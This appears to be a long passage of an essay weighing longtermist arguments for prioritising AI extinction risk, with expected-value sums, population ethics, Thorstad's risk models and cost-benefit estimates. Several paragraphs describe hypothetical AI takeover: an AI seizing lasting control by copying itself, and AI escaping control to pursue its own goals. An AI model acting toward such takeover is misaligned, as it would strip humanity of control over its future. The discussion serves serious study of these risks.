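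In a more extreme version, Bostrom estimates that computers could one day support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. If this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still save 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives in expectation. Bostrom understates this result when he describes it as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is only 10^20 lives.

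Bostrom also does not think we should accept a tiny risk estimate at face value. Suppose scientists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a crucial mistake. If they have, the true risk is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

Bostrom uses these sums to derive a rule of thumb he calls *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intends it for choices people make on behalf of humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

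### Weak and strong longtermism

Weak longtermism is the view that improving the far future is "a key moral priority of our time" (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). A donor could accept this view and still give most of their money to malaria charities, because there can be several key priorities.

Strong longtermism is the view that the far future is the chief consideration in our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill define it as the claim that, in those decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They suggest that the far future begins about 100 years from now.

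Their claim is about how a society or a person spends money when any cause is open to them, and about which career a person chooses. They leave open whether it also holds for other choices, such as having a child. They claim that the best ways to help the far future achieve many times more than helping people now, but not that helping people now achieves little.

These claims are about which option does the most good, and it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to choose that option. A person might do more good by giving away all their savings, yet have no obligation to do so. Greaves and MacAskill therefore argue separately that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the choice breaks no serious moral rule, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. During a war, for example, most people accept that they may have to give up luxuries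 and take risks that nobody could demand of them in peacetime.

Greaves and MacAskill think that decisions about charity and careers usually meet these conditions. If someone has already decided to give away $10,000, donating it to prevent extinction instead of malaria costs them nothing extra. How much a society must give up in total is harder to say, but they think no society is near any plausible limit on that amount. They deny that the argument would excuse atrocities. Even if the French Revolution made the world more democratic in the long run, they write, France could have become a democracy without the Reign of Terror.

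Some reasons to prevent extinction don't involve adding up future lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge and for a more just society. Bostrom also suggests we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These reasons make extinction a grave loss, but on their own they don't show that preventing it should outrank everything else.

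### Why longtermists single out AI

To test strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill compare ways of protecting the far future with one of the best-proven ways of helping people now. Bednets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 spent on them saves 0.025 lives on average. The table shows how many lives Greaves and MacAskill think the same $100 would save, or do as much good as saving, if people spent it on reducing each danger:

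| Danger | With 10^24 future people | With 10^18 | With 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the most cautious estimate of the future population, work on asteroids and pandemics does less good than bednets, and only work on AI does more. Greaves and MacAskill assume that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of that risk. The billion would then reduce the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, and a $100 donation, one ten-millionth as much, would reduce it by 10^-12. Multiplying that by the cautious estimate of 10^14 future lives gives an expected 100 lives saved.

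The 0.1% is deliberately low; a survey of AI researchers had given a median of 5%. Readers who think Hubinger's 10% is a hundred times too high can still use the table. The assumption about what $1 billion would achieve is less secure, because Greaves and MacAskill have no hard evidence for it. But it could be far too optimistic without changing the ranking. With 10^14 future people, the spending would match bednets if it reduced the risk by only one in 400 million.

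Spending money to reduce AI risk could still save fewer lives than spending it on bednets. If there are 10^14 future people, AI has a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 would save just 0.001 lives. Greaves and MacAskill find that combination of assumptions unreasonable but acknowledge that others may disagree.

The comparison with bednets also matters for the harms AI does now. If $100 spent on AI safety does more good than $100 spent on bednets, it also does more good than $100 spent auditing hiring software, unless the audits do more good than bednets or also improve the far future.

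Longtermists also have reasons to prioritise AI in particular. An AI that seized control could last as long as civilisation, because it wouldn't age and could copy itself indefinitely. A dictator who got superintelligence first could use an AI army and police force to prevent any rebellion, then hand power to an AI with the same goals before dying. Vast numbers of people or conscious machines might live under either regime. Longtermists who doubt that creating happy people is good can still want to prevent these outcomes, because either regime would worsen lives that someone was going to live anyway. This reason doesn't apply to preventing an asteroid strike, which mostly affects whether future people exist at all.

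The case also depends on how little others are spending. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that the only major foundation focusing on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. They weren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. MacAskill acknowledges in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that AI safety has since attracted much more money and attention. The table therefore probably overstates what another $100 would do today, though the gap between AI and bednets is so large that the estimate could be far off without changing which ranks higher.

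### A better future or a longer one

MacAskill now doubts that longtermists should concentrate so heavily on survival. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe (*Surviving*) multiplied by how good the future will be if it does (*Flourishing*). He measures Flourishing as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

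Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but would then achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is 8% of that best future. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving the risk alone but ensuring that survivors achieved the best future would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these figures, the loss from a mediocre future is 36 times as large as the loss from catastrophe.

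MacAskill's figure of 10% reflects his view that even a wonderful future might fall far short of the best one. Medieval peasants might have called life in today's rich countries paradise, yet we can see how much is still wrong with it. Future people might be happy and peaceful while making a moral mistake that none of them notices.

MacAskill says the argument fails for anyone with a very high *p(doom)*, their estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In his model, survival is the bigger problem only when the chance of surviving is lower than the share of possible value that survivors would achieve. If that share is 10%, the chance of catastrophe must be above 90% for survival to be the bigger problem.

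MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, use a similar calculation against maxipok. They imagine that terrorists have biological weapons that give them a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 without the world government and nothing after extinction, its expected value changes like this:

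(0.01 × 100) + (1 × −5) = −4

The world government gains one point by preventing extinction and loses five by making life worse for everyone who survives. Under Bostrom's rule, it is still the better choice, because it makes extinction less likely and a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

Maxipok would be safer to follow if nearly every possible future were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best one, in which case people need only make sure humanity reaches that stage. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator might learn what was right and not care, or avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide up the stars and use them well or badly, producing outcomes between excellent and worthless.

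MacAskill and Assadi also think that decisions short of an existential catastrophe could have permanent effects. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their article, describes how an AI could enforce a constitution for as long as civilisation lasts, by keeping backup copies of itself and checking that its goals hadn't changed. Whoever wrote the constitution might decide how people live for millions of years. They therefore want longtermists to work on any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include which values developers give the first very powerful AI systems, and whether powerful countries stay democratic while AI is improving fastest. They also want to prevent any one company or country from controlling advanced AI. This brings them closer to the critics at DAIR, who complained in 2023 about power concentrating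 in a few hands.

MacAskill claims only that improving the future's quality and ensuring survival are of broadly similar importance, not that quality should come first. He mainly doubts whether anyone can do much to improve quality, but he thinks it is worth finding out, because work on AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade ago.

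## Objections to longtermism, and the replies

Longtermists multiply an enormous number of possible future lives by a small change in the chance that those lives will occur. Critics dispute both numbers, and some say that nobody should base a decision on the result. Others object more to the people who find the argument convenient than to the calculation itself.

### People who might never exist

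Parfit thought that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99%, because of all the people who would then never live. Many readers feel otherwise, since nobody would be left to miss the lost centuries. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Person-affecting views turn this thought into a theory, on which extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but the empty centuries afterwards would add nothing to the loss.

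The person-affecting view is hard to hold consistently. The best-known difficulty is the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit described. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so anything that changes when parents meet or conceive also changes who exists. Suppose a government uses up its natural resources. The policy affects jobs, travel and marriages, and after three centuries almost nobody alive would have existed if the government had conserved them. These people are poorer than the people who would have lived in their place. But if their lives are still worth living, the policy wasn't worse for any of them, so on a strict person-affecting view there was nothing wrong with it. By the same reasoning, there would be nothing wrong with causing most of the long-run damage from climate change, which many critics of longtermism want to condemn.

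Another problem is that if existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, it isn't bad to create a child who will live briefly in agony. Hardly anyone accepts this, and many defenders of this view therefore adopt an *asymmetry*, on which we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. They have struggled to explain why possible suffering counts when possible happiness doesn't. The asymmetry also has the alarming consequence that a future without people looks better than any realistic alternative, because any long future will contain some people whose lives are worse than nothing, and the happy lives around them don't count.

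The philosopher John Broome showed that "neutral" can't mean "equally good". A couple might have no child, a child with a chronic illness, or the same child cured. If adding a happy child leaves the world exactly as good as before, then having the ill child and having the cured child are each exactly as good as having no child, and so as good as each other, even though the cured child is better off.

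Longtermists usually hold the *total view*, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being overall. This view has a problem too. Suppose a wonderful life is worth 100 units and a life barely worth living is worth 0.1. Ten billion wonderful lives come to a trillion units, so more than 10 trillion lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent decades looking for a theory that avoided it without implying something as bad. Gustaf Arrhenius later drew up several short lists of conditions that seem obvious to most people, and proved for each list that no theory can satisfy every condition on it. The problems with person-affecting views therefore don't show that the total view is correct.

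Common sense is also less neutral than Narveson supposed. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, published in 2022, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that people thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Someone might reasonably give possible lives some weight, but less than existing ones. The numbers are so large that a moderate discount changes little. If each possible life counted a thousandth as much as an existing one, Bostrom's reduction in extinction risk of one in 100 million would still be worth 100,000 existing lives.

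### Acting on a future nobody can foresee

Even if future people count fully, we may have no idea how to help them. *Cluelessness* (Hilary Greaves, 2016) distinguishes two versions of this worry. In the first, helping a stranger across the road may change when they next conceive a child, and so which people are born from then on. But you have no more reason to think that helping will lead to a future tyrant than that not helping will, so the unknown effects cancel out in the expected value.

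Greaves thought other cases were harder because they involve what she called *complex cluelessness*, in which there are specific reasons pointing in opposite directions and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Saving children with bednets, for example, might increase the population, or reduce it if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. A larger population might bring more inventors or more pollution.

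Work on AI safety is open to the same doubt. People who feared unsafe AI helped found OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and those companies now lead the race that Jacob Coxon warned about. It is hard to say whether their founders made extinction more or less likely.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) argues that cluelessness is a problem for anyone who ranks charities by their total effects. Suppose the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, and that a choice is permissible unless some alternative does better across the whole range. A donor who cares about all the consequences may then be free to pay for treats for seriously ill children instead of bednets, because either gift might turn out better in the long run. The donor can avoid this problem by counting only foreseeable effects, but needs a reason other than convenience for ignoring the rest.

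In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers how quickly our influence fades, a narrower question that arithmetic can help answer. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The money could instead go towards making humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years, but this helps only until some later event makes the effort irrelevant. For example, a different catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or another intelligent species might take humanity's place.

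If the chance of such an event is r per year, the benefit lasts 1/r years on average. Tarsney supposes, very cautiously, that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, it would raise its chances by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, and so raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. If Earth continues to produce 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the expected gain is:

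(2 × 10^-14) × (6 × 10^9) ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r

The longtermist intervention beats the public health programmes only if r is below about one in 80 million per year. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might be higher than that.

The requirement is much looser if people settle other stars, because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the time spent travelling. With ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light and 300 million people around an average star, r need only be below about one in 7,400 a year. The limit on r also depends on how much the money lowers the risk and how much well-being the future holds. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in 10 billion, and the future Earth held 100 times as much well-being as today's, r could be as high as 0.6% a year even if people never left the solar system.

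Tarsney then points out that because we are unsure of r, we should average over its possible values rather than choose one, and the average favours longtermism. In the model with space settlement, an r of one in 10 million makes the survival grant 1.45 billion times as valuable as the health grant. Someone who gives that scenario only a one-in-a-million chance should still value the survival grant 1,450 times as highly as the health grant. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism rests either on debatable guesses about the future or on a willingness to act on minuscule probabilities.

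### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Longtermists often support their case with high estimates of existential risk, such as Ord's one in six for the next hundred years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) shows that such estimates can weaken the case. He calculates how little is gained by surviving this century if every later one is just as dangerous.

Suppose that humanity runs the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives has the same value, v. The expected value of the whole future is:

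v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and doesn't affect later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value, v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the project is worth:

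(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The gain depends on the fraction of this century's risk that is removed, whatever the starting level. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19% removes a twentieth of it, which gains 5% of one century's value. Reducing it from 2% to 1.9% gains the same amount. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's value, v.

With 10 billion people per century, 5% of v is 500 million lives. That is a vast amount of good, but Bostrom's method gave 100 trillion lives for the same percentage point, 200,000 times as many. Thorstad's model also narrows AI safety's advantage over bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figures, AI safety saved a life for $1 and bednets for $4,000. They expected $1 billion to reduce the risk by one in 100,000. In Thorstad's model, with a risk of 20% per century, that reduction is worth 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. AI safety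 would still cost half as much per life as bednets, but a slightly less hopeful guess about what $1 billion can do would erase that advantage.

Some obvious repairs don't help much. Suppose each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times this one. At 20% risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would still gain only half of this century's value. If centuries are instead equally valuable, but one project could remove a tenth of the risk in every century forever, it would gain five ninths of a century's value.

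In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that mathematical errors make leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk far too high. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, for example, assumes that humanity lasts a billion years, or 10 million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long at a constant extinction risk, humanity would have to keep that risk below about two in a million per century.

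### The time of perils

In Thorstad's model, reducing the risk again has very large value if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. He calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Ord expresses the same idea with his image of humanity crossing a narrow ledge.

The table shows what it is worth to remove a tenth of this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, in centuries of human life. The answer depends on how long the danger lasts and how safe humanity is afterwards:

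| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The longtermist argument therefore depends on the danger being brief and the safety afterwards being nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with one who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

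Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting extinction risk to fall sharply are weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would reduce the risk a hundredfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an economics researcher, argued that richer societies would spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. His model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth.

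Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for AI because it raises too many separate questions. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other danger. Such a system could watch for engineered viruses, enforce treaties between rivals and keep its goals unchanged for millions of years. People who expect superintelligence within decades also expect the period of danger to be short. On this view, AI is the greatest danger and also the way to control all the others. This would explain why a longtermist might care more about AI than about nuclear war, since people who survive a nuclear crisis still face the next one.

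The argument depends on a lot going right. If Narayanan and Kapoor are correct that AI is a normal technology, AI will not become such a guardian. If several powerful AI systems compete, the future might be more dangerous than the present. A guardian strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also make a tyranny permanent.

Longtermists can reply that they don't have to be sure of any of this. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to the table's most favourable case would still value the reduction at about 16 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about the long-run risk. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Suppose annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible. Humanity has almost no chance of lasting 10,000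 years at the higher risk and a 37% chance at the lower one, so the average is about 18%. Averaging the two annual risks first would give a 0.4% chance.

### Small chances of enormous prizes

Longtermism still holds up under both Tarsney's and Thorstad's calculations if we average over possibilities, but most of the expected value may then come from scenarios that the longtermist considers unlikely. Whether that is acceptable depends on how unlikely those scenarios are.

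Bostrom himself gave a reason for caution in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), adapting an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. An unarmed man stops the philosopher Blaise Pascal and asks for his wallet, promising to use magic powers to return something far more valuable. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But if Pascal puts the chance that he is honest at one in a quadrillion, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value as long as the man promises more than a quadrillion times what it holds. Bigger promises may be less believable, but that answers the objection only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promises grow.

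Philosophers use the name *fanaticism* for the view that exposes Pascal to this. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that a gamble with any chance of winning above zero is better than any certain benefit, if the prize is large enough. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one child from malaria or to fund research that has an almost zero chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems wrong to him too, but argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism has worse implications.

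He first questions how far we should trust our intuitions about small probabilities. People often treat them as zero, and subjects in one experiment would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He then describes a series of trades, starting with one life saved for certain. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than that, and accepting another tiny drop in probability to save vastly more lives seems better again. After about 21 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If each trade was an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

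Wilkinson concedes that one could refuse some trade along the way, but he thinks a different argument is much harder to resist. To avoid fanaticism, many economists put a ceiling on how much value can count, so that each extra happy life adds less as the total grows. But the worth of a gamble then depends on how much happiness the world already contains, including past happiness. A donor choosing between bednets and a long shot might need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, though neither gift could affect them. Wilkinson has since defended a version of this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

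In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney suggests a way out that he calls permissivism. On this view, neither the safe option nor the gamble has to be better, so a donor may reasonably choose either. That seems to me too permissive to guide a choice, but it does let someone turn down one long shot without having to refuse them all.

How much any of this matters for AI depends on whose effort one considers. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 donation has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing catastrophe, and donating on those odds sounds fanatical. But $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance, and a serious effort by several governments might have a much better one. Voting is similar, since one vote almost never decides an election but all the votes together always do. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who says it would be overconfident to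 give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. The charge of fanaticism is fairest against calculations that rely on the largest numbers, such as 10^52 simulated lives.

### Whom the view serves

Other critics focus more on how people use the calculation than on whether it is correct. Amia Srinivasan reviewed a book by MacAskill in the London Review of Books in 2015, before longtermism was widely known. She objected that effective altruists advise individuals on how to spend their money within the existing economic system but say little about changing it, which suits those who benefit from that system. In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), Alice Crary extends the objection to longtermism, which she thinks draws attention away from the institutions that harm people now and gives moral cover to the billionaires who fund it.

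Critics can point to Sam Bankman-Fried, who paid for longtermist projects with money from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. They can also point to Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and so do more to shape the future.

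*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, makes the broadest accusation. It groups longtermism with effective altruism and five other movements, including transhumanism, whose followers want to use technology to enhance human beings. "TESCREAL" is an acronym of the seven names. Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind the race to build general AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices persist among the people building it. In their view, companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability while they centralise power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, rather than one system meant to do everything.

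The historical link to eugenics has some basis. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But a view's origins don't show that it is false, and MacAskill's premise that everyone counts equally, whenever they live, contradicts the eugenicists' ranking of people by supposed worth. The acronym also groups people who want opposite things, since some transhumanists want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and some longtermists want to ban it. As for the companies, Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that several of their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

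Beckstead's comparison is harder to dismiss, because it follows from ranking lives by their effects on the far future. A longtermist can answer that other things are not equal, since saving a life in a poor country costs far less. That is a good reason to give to poor countries, but it makes people's claim to help depend on how much it costs to save them. Someone who finds this offensive can insist that people count equally when we decide whom to rescue, regardless of what they might later invent.

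The charge that longtermism neglects the poor is also partly right. Strong longtermism implies that a donor about to pay for bednets would do more good by paying for something else. But longtermists could draw on other spending instead of taking money from the poor. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

### A future without humans

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's thread, Dan Hendrycks attacked utilitarian reasoning for the opposite fault, that it might not protect humanity at all. Hendrycks is a prominent campaigner against extinction and directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement of 2023. His *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warned that people at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines.

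The worry comes from the total view. If well-being is all that matters and a machine can produce more of it from the same energy, then resources spent on humans are wasted. In Tarsney's figures, an average star could support 300 million people on planets like ours, or the equivalent of 10^25 happy human lives in computers, about 30 million billion times as many. The largest longtermist numbers were always mostly about simulated minds. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, finds that if we should always produce the best outcome, then every existing theory that ranks outcomes by well-being alone, not only total utilitarianism, recommends giving everything to such machines.

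Hendrycks accepts that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company wants humanity to die out. But he imagines a public vote to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who thought AI would govern better might see the vote as a disastrous mistake and release systems able to overturn it, accepting some risk of extinction. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. He also lists marriages and shared houses that connect Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, but these ties are poor evidence of what anyone would do in such a crisis.

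Utilitarians have good practical reasons to protect humanity anyway. Nobody knows whether machines can feel anything, and a universe of unconscious machines would be worth nothing on the utilitarian theory. An AI that escaped control might also pursue goals that don't include anyone's happiness. But these reasons depend on facts that could change. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that work on making AI share human preferences has no clear utilitarian value, because AI will probably satisfy its own preferences either way. Its author allows that such work could matter a great deal if it made future minds more likely to be conscious.

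Hendrycks would replace utilitarianism with Eigenism, the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This protects humans from being replaced by AIs that aren't closely connected to us. But it also gives us much less reason to care about people a million years from now, and it seems to allow people to favour their own nation or culture, which he would have to explain. A simpler protection is a moral rule against killing or disempowering people to increase total wellbeing. Greaves and MacAskill already exclude choices that break serious moral rules, so their version of longtermism needn't permit a takeover. A longtermist who rejects such rules has no comparable defence.

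### Which objections reach only strong longtermism

The calculations by Tarsney and Thorstad, and the case against fanaticism, all concern how much more good we can do for the far future than for people now. Strong longtermism holds only if we can do far more, so it fails if these objections succeed. Weak longtermism requires only that improving the far future be a key priority, and a project that gained 5% of a century's value could easily qualify. Thorstad accepts that preventing existential catastrophe may be quite valuable. The complaint that longtermism neglects the living also applies mainly to the strong version, since weak longtermism allows other priorities.

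A person-affecting view is more damaging because it stops both weak and strong longtermism from counting the loss of future lives. Longtermists could then only try to improve the lives of whoever will exist, and on a strict person-affecting view the non-identity problem makes even that difficult. Complex cluelessness would also undermine both versions if it were total, but then nobody could rank near-term charities by their overall effects either. Hendrycks's objection applies to any longtermist, weak or strong, who counts only well-being and accepts no limits on how to increase it. Longtermists of either kind can reject the replacement of humans if they value humanity's survival for its own sake.

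## The case for priority that counts only people alive now

Most objections to longtermism concern people who don't exist yet. Someone who accepts them all still has reason to fear extinction if it could happen within a few decades, because most of the people it would kill are already alive.

The simplest version of this argument multiplies the chance that AI kills everyone by the number of people alive. If AI has a one-in-8,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is one million, about four times as many people as war and massacre killed in 2025. One in 8,000 is 0.0125%, and Evan Hubinger's estimate is at least 800 times that. An expected million deaths differs from a million certain ones, because in 7,999 cases out of 8,000 nobody dies, but governments often pay to prevent things that probably won't happen.

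Concern about extinction from AI therefore does not have to rest on longtermism, even though longtermists developed many of the arguments for it. Without longtermism, however, the concern is justified only if the danger is near and its probability is not tiny.

### Alexander's and Nanda's posts

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* that effective altruists should stop leading with philosophy by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He cited a forecast that gave AI able to transform the world a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. For anyone under about 50, he wrote, AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought that leaving out future generations would also focus objections on the question that matters, whether there really is a high chance of everyone dying soon.

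Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models and had just joined Anthropic, had made a similar case two months earlier. Nanda (2022) argued in *Post 45* that most of what effective altruists recommend is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or if engineered diseases and other biological dangers have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda is sceptical of the total view, gives more weight to people alive now and doesn't really consider himself a longtermist. He said these disagreements made almost no difference to his work.

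Nanda called the two claims "really weird beliefs" and thought newcomers were right to doubt them. He also accepted that anyone who rejects both should disagree with how effective altruists spend most of their money, unless longtermism justifies that spending.

If only people alive now count, Parfit's war that kills everyone is only slightly worse than the one that kills 99%. Nanda therefore cares less than a longtermist would about whether a catastrophe kills everyone or almost everyone. By this argument, anything that might kill billions of people deserves high priority, whether or not it would cause extinction.

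### What a government would pay

Governments already use the *value of a statistical life* to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Officials estimate it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. American agencies base their estimates mainly on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The current value is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a web page the department keeps up to date.

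Now suppose some measure lowered the risk that AI kills all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points:

340,000,000 × 0.001 = 340,000 expected deaths averted

340,000 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 trillion

That is about a sixth of annual US economic output. The sum includes only people living in the United States today.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make this case more fully, considering AI, pandemics and nuclear war together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate at least a 17% chance of one in the next hundred years. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

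They then describe a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to biological defences, such as prototype vaccines and a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water. The rest would pay for work on nuclear risk and for research on AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole set would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and value it as follows:

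1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

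The measures pass the test even with a discount rate that any longtermist would reject. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure and less severe assumptions about discounting and the value of a life, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened. He then models a selfish person who divides income between consumption and safety, and runs the model ten million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1%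 of national income every year until the danger had passed. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest.

### Weak points in the sums

The runs of Jones's model in which the best spending is zero combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much each dollar reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 imagined worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell. This is a judgement about the whole set of measures. At most $10 billion of the money is for AI, so the set might be worth its cost because of its vaccines even if the AI research achieved nothing. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000. We could not test by experiment whether researchers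 had achieved that reduction, though it sounds easy to achieve.

The effect of spending on the risk is very uncertain. Jones's middle case assumes, without data, that half of the risk cannot be removed and that spending a year's national income would remove half of the rest. The first $1 billion would then eliminate about one part in 83,000 of the total risk. Greaves and MacAskill assumed, also without data, that $1 billion would eliminate one part in 100, roughly 800 times as much.

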